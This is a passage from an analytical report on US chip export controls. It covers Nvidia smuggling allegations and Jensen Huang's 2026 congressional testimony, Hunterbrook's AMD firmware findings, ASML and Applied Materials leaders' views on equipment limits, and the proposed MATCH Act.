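Public evidence against the claim soon grew. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. One company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

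In his House interview on 1 December 2026, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Asked repeatedly whether he stood by his earlier remarks, he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

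Nvidia's chips go into other firms' computers, which then pass to data centres and cloud companies. Jensen Huang said the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). CBS News reported that he also had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers do not send chips to China.

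Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia's inspectors later had difficulty at Megaspeed's data centres, where computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was reluctant to have every box inspected. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025.

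Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. An unopened box or a customer that resists inspection is a reason for suspicion, but neither shows where the chips went.

By his own account, Huang knew about the government's investigation before he said there was no evidence of any diversion. When Elizabeth Warren challenged him on such statements, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). An investigation is not proof, so he may have believed what he said about Megaspeed. But his 2025 claim covered every customer and everyone further down the chain, and he now says Nvidia cannot see that far. He had grounds to say that Nvidia had found no diversion, which is a much weaker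 claim.

Huang also either remembered more or was better prepared at the second hearing. The House committee says that on 1 December he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company, or what checks it had made. On 3 December he told the Senate about the boxes. Teter was interviewed by House investigators between the two hearings, and AP describes Teter's testimony and Huang's as contradictory.

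Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and was reinstated soon afterward. He denies ever giving the executive sensitive or confidential information.

In his written Senate statement, Huang said he did not think Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was sending them on to China or would do so. This carefully limited defence depends on what Nvidia believed, and so on how closely it checked its buyers. US export rules define knowledge more broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The House chairmen's charge of "willful blindness", which they have not proved, therefore matters legally as well as politically.

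### AMD's firmware and the short seller

On 19 November 2026, Hunterbrook Media published an investigation into AMD firmware, the startup code that helps a server initialise its processor. An affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, had shorted AMD's shares, so it would profit if they fell. They closed down 7.72% that day, according to Caixin, though Mast's release of the licence records the same day may have contributed.

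Hunterbrook said it found at least six newer versions of AMD firmware in server updates that IEIT Systems released after the US added it to the Entity List, The Economic Times reports. One, from October 2026, contained AMD code written after the restrictions began. Hunterbrook also found nearly identical firmware at three other server makers: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. Kaytus's audited accounts list IEIT as its ultimate owner. The parties to a lawsuit about Aivres's ownership settled without a ruling on who owns the company.

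Hunterbrook did not show whether IEIT got the code from AMD, a distributor or another partner, or whether the sender had a licence. It also did not show that AMD had illegally sold restricted chips to China. Reuters could not verify the allegations. An AMD spokesperson told Bloomberg that Hunterbrook had distorted how the company does business and that AMD complies with US export law, as 정 reported in *AMD, 中 수출 제재 위반 의혹에 주가 8% 급락* (2026).

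Hunterbrook's short position gives it a motive to exaggerate, but other specialists can check the firmware files. The bigger weakness is that the files show what IEIT had but not who supplied it. If AMD dealt only with companies that were not on the Entity List, the question is what it knew about their owners.

Nvidia faces that question about some of the same companies. Maginfra and Aivres also appear in its licence applications for China, and the House committee has called them possible smuggling fronts, J News Network reports. The committee's summary cites public reports that raise questions about diversion risk, so this is a suspicion so far. Still, the overlap suggests that checking chip buyers one at a time may miss networks that buy from several American suppliers.

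### How many chips, and can Nvidia's new checks find them?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a nuisance or a major source of China's computing power. Heim's figure for TSMC is larger, but it counts dies for Huawei's weaker accelerators, so adding the two would mean little.

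On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced new compliance measures. The most concrete is a requirement that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

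Nvidia also promised to apply the November remote access rule worldwide and to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It is hiring a chief compliance officer, has appointed a vice president to lead a national security team, and has a new board committee to oversee exports. Stepansky (2026) called the measures a pivot by Huang, who had long lobbied for looser limits, in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*. But the measures deal mainly with enforcement, and Huang can support catching smugglers while still wanting to sell more chips to China legally.

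Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, about 3% of the number companies sought to sell to China in the six months covered by Mast's records. It works only if the customer runs it and, presumably, the chip is switched on, so Nvidia would not have learned much from it about the computers sitting in Megaspeed's boxes. Nvidia would have learned more from physical inspections, if Megaspeed had allowed them.

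Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone and that governments have to help. Congress may do so by passing the Chip Security Act, which has support in both parties and would legally require location checks on advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD would then no longer decide for themselves which customers to track.

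## What have the leaders of ASML and Applied Materials said about limits on chipmaking machines?

China would need fewer smuggled chips if its factories could make good ones, but they still depend on foreign machines for that. ASML's two chief executives have argued that limits on those machines hurt the company and push China to build replacements. Gary Dickerson of Applied Materials has said less about policy and more about lost revenue and foreign rivals that face looser rules. The warnings about revenue seem too pessimistic so far, because both companies' sales to China grew strongly after the controls began. It is harder to judge whether the limits are pushing China to build replacements.

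### Why machines have their own controls

A lithography machine sold to China can add to the country's chip output for well over a decade, whereas an accelerator adds a fixed amount of computing power and goes out of date within a few years.

Machines are also easier to control. Few companies make them, and they need constant attention. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

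A factory without EUV can still make some advanced chips with immersion DUV by exposing each wafer several times, though the process costs more and yields fewer working chips. Chinese engineers have used it to make Huawei's AI chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The dispute over export controls has therefore moved from EUV to DUV.

ASML needs Dutch licences for its most advanced exports. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. From September 2023 it also required licences for the newer immersion DUV models, though ASML could fill some orders until the end of that year. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older models that the US rule of October 2023 had covered. Spare parts and software updates for controlled machines also need Dutch licences,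 but the government has let ASML keep servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories.

### Wennink: ASML had given up enough

In December 2022 Peter Wennink told the Dutch newspaper NRC that ASML had already made its sacrifice by giving up EUV sales to China. He said China accounted for about 15% of ASML's sales, compared with 25% or more than 30% at American toolmakers. China's actual share that year was 14% at ASML and 28% at Applied Materials, which supports his comparison.

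On an earnings call in January 2023, he described a chip industry "bifurcating into blocs", according to Fortune (2023). He told Bloomberg the same month that if China could not get the machines, it would eventually develop them itself, though this would take time. He gave no date, so nothing since then could prove him wrong. A supporter of the controls could also agree with him, since the controls are meant to delay China.

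Wennink was blunter after he left ASML. In July 2024, less than three months into retirement and no longer speaking for the company, he told the Dutch radio station BNR that ideology was driving the debate more than facts or data.

### Fouquet: economic motives and a long lag

Christophe Fouquet made a similar complaint while still ASML's chief executive. At a Citi conference in September 2024, he said US export curbs had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case for them was "getting harder and harder" to make (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*). The South China Morning Post reported that in London the next month, he predicted more US pressure on allies and asked, "What is right for Europe?"

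He has a point about motives. The December 2024 equipment rule was meant partly to impair China's chip industry, and the sponsors of the latest bill talk openly about a level playing field for American firms. But an economic motive does not rule out a security one, because a weaker Chinese chip industry also means fewer chips for China's military.

Fouquet's estimates of China's position fit ASML's case less well. In July 2024 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China was a decade behind in chip technology and would struggle to recreate EUV machines, according to Fortune (2024). That December he told NRC that the EUV ban would leave Chinese chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind the West, as TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024) reports.

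If he is right, the EUV ban has been very effective, at least at slowing China down. That is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's general claim that export controls fail. It fits better with Wennink's prediction, because China could take 15 years and still succeed.

But the estimate is about manufacturing, and a country 10 years behind in chipmaking machines can be less far behind in AI. Chinese factories have made advanced chips with DUV machines, and Chinese developers have also used American chips. The lag most affects how many good accelerators China can make and what each one costs.

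It may also be too long. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips, which the government was aiming for in 2028. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Xiang has reasons to be optimistic, and a prototype is far from a machine that runs all day in a factory. ChinaTalk judges that China is at or near the level it needs in etching and deposition (laying down thin films), but not in lithography.

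### What Fouquet wants in 2026

In May 2026 Fouquet called for "more consistent rules" in a Reuters interview in Antwerp, according to the Global Times. The DUV tools ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, which he said was eight generations old. He warned that tighter limits would push China to create competing tools.

In another interview that month, he borrowed an argument from Huang, saying that Nvidia had found a balance by selling China chips a few generations old and that ASML should be able to do the same. The copy published by AIChief has him putting Nvidia's gap at about eight generations and ASML's at "two or three". Those numbers appear to be swapped, because the H200 is only one generation behind Blackwell and he told Reuters that ASML's own tools were eight generations behind. His argument also makes sense only if the numbers are swapped, since a company already selling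 much older technology than Nvidia can reasonably ask for looser limits.

Comparing old machines to old chips is still flawed, because an old chip does a fixed amount of work, while skilled engineers can use a 2015 machine to print chips far better than those made in 2015.

Fouquet also addresses both investors and lawmakers. The same interview ran under a headline to the effect that no competitor threatened ASML, which is what investors want to hear. Lawmakers hear from him that restrictions will create a Chinese rival. Both claims can be true if that rival is many years away, but then the threat is a weak reason to loosen the rules now.

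### The MATCH Act

The bill he was arguing against is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work in stages:

- Within 60 days of enactment, US officials would list the machines and the Chinese factories to be covered.
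- Within 150 days, allies that make such machines would have to stop selling them anywhere in China. They would also have to require licences for supplying or servicing equipment at the listed factories, and refuse those licences as a rule.
- If an ally did not comply, the United States would impose both controls itself. It could claim authority over a foreign machine with any controlled US content at all, or with chips presumed to come from US technology.

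Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The House text expires after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as making the controls permanent.

The bill would end all of ASML's immersion DUV sales to China, which Dutch rules now restrict only in part, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026). The listed factories would include those of Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and SMIC, China's largest foundry.

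The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 in April (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). By July its backers were trying to attach it and two chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed.

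Negotiators softened the servicing rules. ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. How much this helps ASML depends on how officials judge the applications. The House text also required licences but directed officials to refuse them.

### The sponsors' case

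Supporters start from what they call "allied asymmetry", which the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the Nebraska Republican leading the Senate bill, describes as allies supplying tools and servicing that US firms may not sell. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV machines the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain. It thinks ending servicing of these machines could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years.

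John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, wrote to the secretary of state in April to urge limits on DUV shipments that ASML planned for the autumn (Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026)). He has also responded to Fouquet's warning about a Chinese rival by arguing against sales to China. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out.

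Servicing the machines already in China may now matter more than selling new ones. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and the consultancy CTS estimates that 343 of ASML's immersion systems are in the country. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+ expects factories' yields to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

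ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and they could keep doing the work for another employer at a higher salary. Parts are a bigger problem. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised parts are common in the industry. China would probably lose much of its output, but not all, though nobody has tested this on a fleet of several hundred machines.

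### The Dutch objections and ASML's losses

The Dutch government says it shares US worries about uncontrolled exports of chip technology but wants to make its own rules. In formal answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that European law treats all countries alike and requires each licence to be judged on its merits. Refusing all licences for China would break both principles.

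Sjoerdsma took the argument to Washington in June and called his lobbying of Congress "exceptional", The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reports. He said export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Also in June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick accused ASML of letting one of its most sophisticated machines reach China, which ASML denied.

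The Dutch government hardened its tone on the US MATCH Act in November. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. If it passes anyway, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it.

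ASML could also break one country's law by obeying the other's. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that a new Chinese decree lets Beijing list and punish foreign organisations that help carry out such laws (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

Estimates of what ASML would lose vary widely. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual figure for servicing revenue and up to $9 billion for all Chinese sales. It also reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. That would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. This is far more than China pays for servicing, so his figure presumably includes lost machine sales.

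In October Dassen said the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. On that quarter's earnings call, Fouquet said that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond. ASML has evidently not yet lost its Chinese customers to the country's push for domestic tools.

### Dickerson: lost sales and foreign rivals

On 12 October 2022, within days of the first rule, Applied Materials estimated that it would lose about $400 million in sales in the quarter then ending because of the rule. In November it put the cost for fiscal 2023 at up to $2.5 billion, before any relief from licences. These were company estimates more than Dickerson's personal opinions.

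In February 2025, Applied Materials' finance chief, Brice Hill, estimated that new restrictions would cost the company about $400 million that fiscal year. In an October 2025 filing, the company said it expected the Bureau of Industry and Security's affiliates rule, since suspended, to cost it $600 million in fiscal 2026.

Dickerson himself has spoken more generally. In August 2025 he blamed economic and policy conditions for greater uncertainty, including in China. In late 2025 he complained to analysts that US restrictions kept Applied out of parts of the Chinese market where foreign competitors could still sell. The complaint is fair about servicing, since ChinaTalk confirms that Applied is not allowed to service tools in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are.

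Applied's record weakens its position a little. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. In 2021 and 2022, Applied sent equipment for implanting ions in silicon to its South Korean subsidiary, which assembled it and shipped it to SMIC without US licences. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the government was investigating. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay about $252 million to settle with BIS, roughly twice the value of the shipments, which is about the legal maximum. When it made the shipments, Applied was already losing business to rivals that faced no such rule. That may explain the temptation, but the case also shows why officials distrust exports that pass through a third country.

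### Did the predicted losses come?

The shares below come from the companies' accounts, except ASML's for 2025, which is an estimate. Applied's fiscal year ends in October.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | China's share of Applied's sales | What the companies had predicted for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 28% | Applied: $400 million lost in one quarter |
| 2023 | 26% | 27% | Applied: up to $2.5 billion lost |
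| 2024 | 36% | 37% | ASML: controls to cost it 10–15% of its 2023 China sales |
| 2025 | about 29% | 30% | ASML: China to fall to about 20% of sales; Applied: $400 million lost |

IO+ puts China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 33%, but that figure appears to cover only machine sales. NL Times reports that ASML earned €27 billion in China from 2023 to 2025. Subtracting the €17.4 billion reported for 2023 and 2024 leaves about €9.6 billion for 2025, or 29% of ASML's total revenue that year.

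Applied's sales to China were flat in fiscal 2023, at about $7.2 billion, and then rose to about $10.1 billion. ASML's sales to China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. The controls probably blocked some sales, but Chinese factories bought so much equipment for older kinds of chip that the losses hardly show in the totals. Some of that buying was stockpiling, which the threat of further controls encouraged.

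ASML again expects China to make up about 20% of its sales in 2026. It still held that forecast with a quarter of the year left, so the long-predicted fall in China's share may have arrived. Because AI demand is raising ASML's sales elsewhere, that share could fall without a large drop in revenue from China.

### Two complaints about fairness

ASML and Applied both say the rules favour their foreign competitors. Wennink said ASML had given up sales of its best product while American firms kept selling. Dickerson says Applied has lost customers that foreign firms can still serve.

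Each leader was right about a particular time and product. ASML lost EUV sales from 2019, three years before the broad US rules, and in 2022 China's share of sales was half as large at ASML as at Applied. By 2024 the two shares were almost equal, so Wennink's comparison no longer held. The gap in servicing is newer and favours ASML.

The two complaints also have opposite remedies. The MATCH Act would address Dickerson's complaint by putting ASML under the limits that Applied already faces. Washington could also make the rules equal by letting Applied back into Chinese factories, which would suit both companies but defeat the purpose of the controls.
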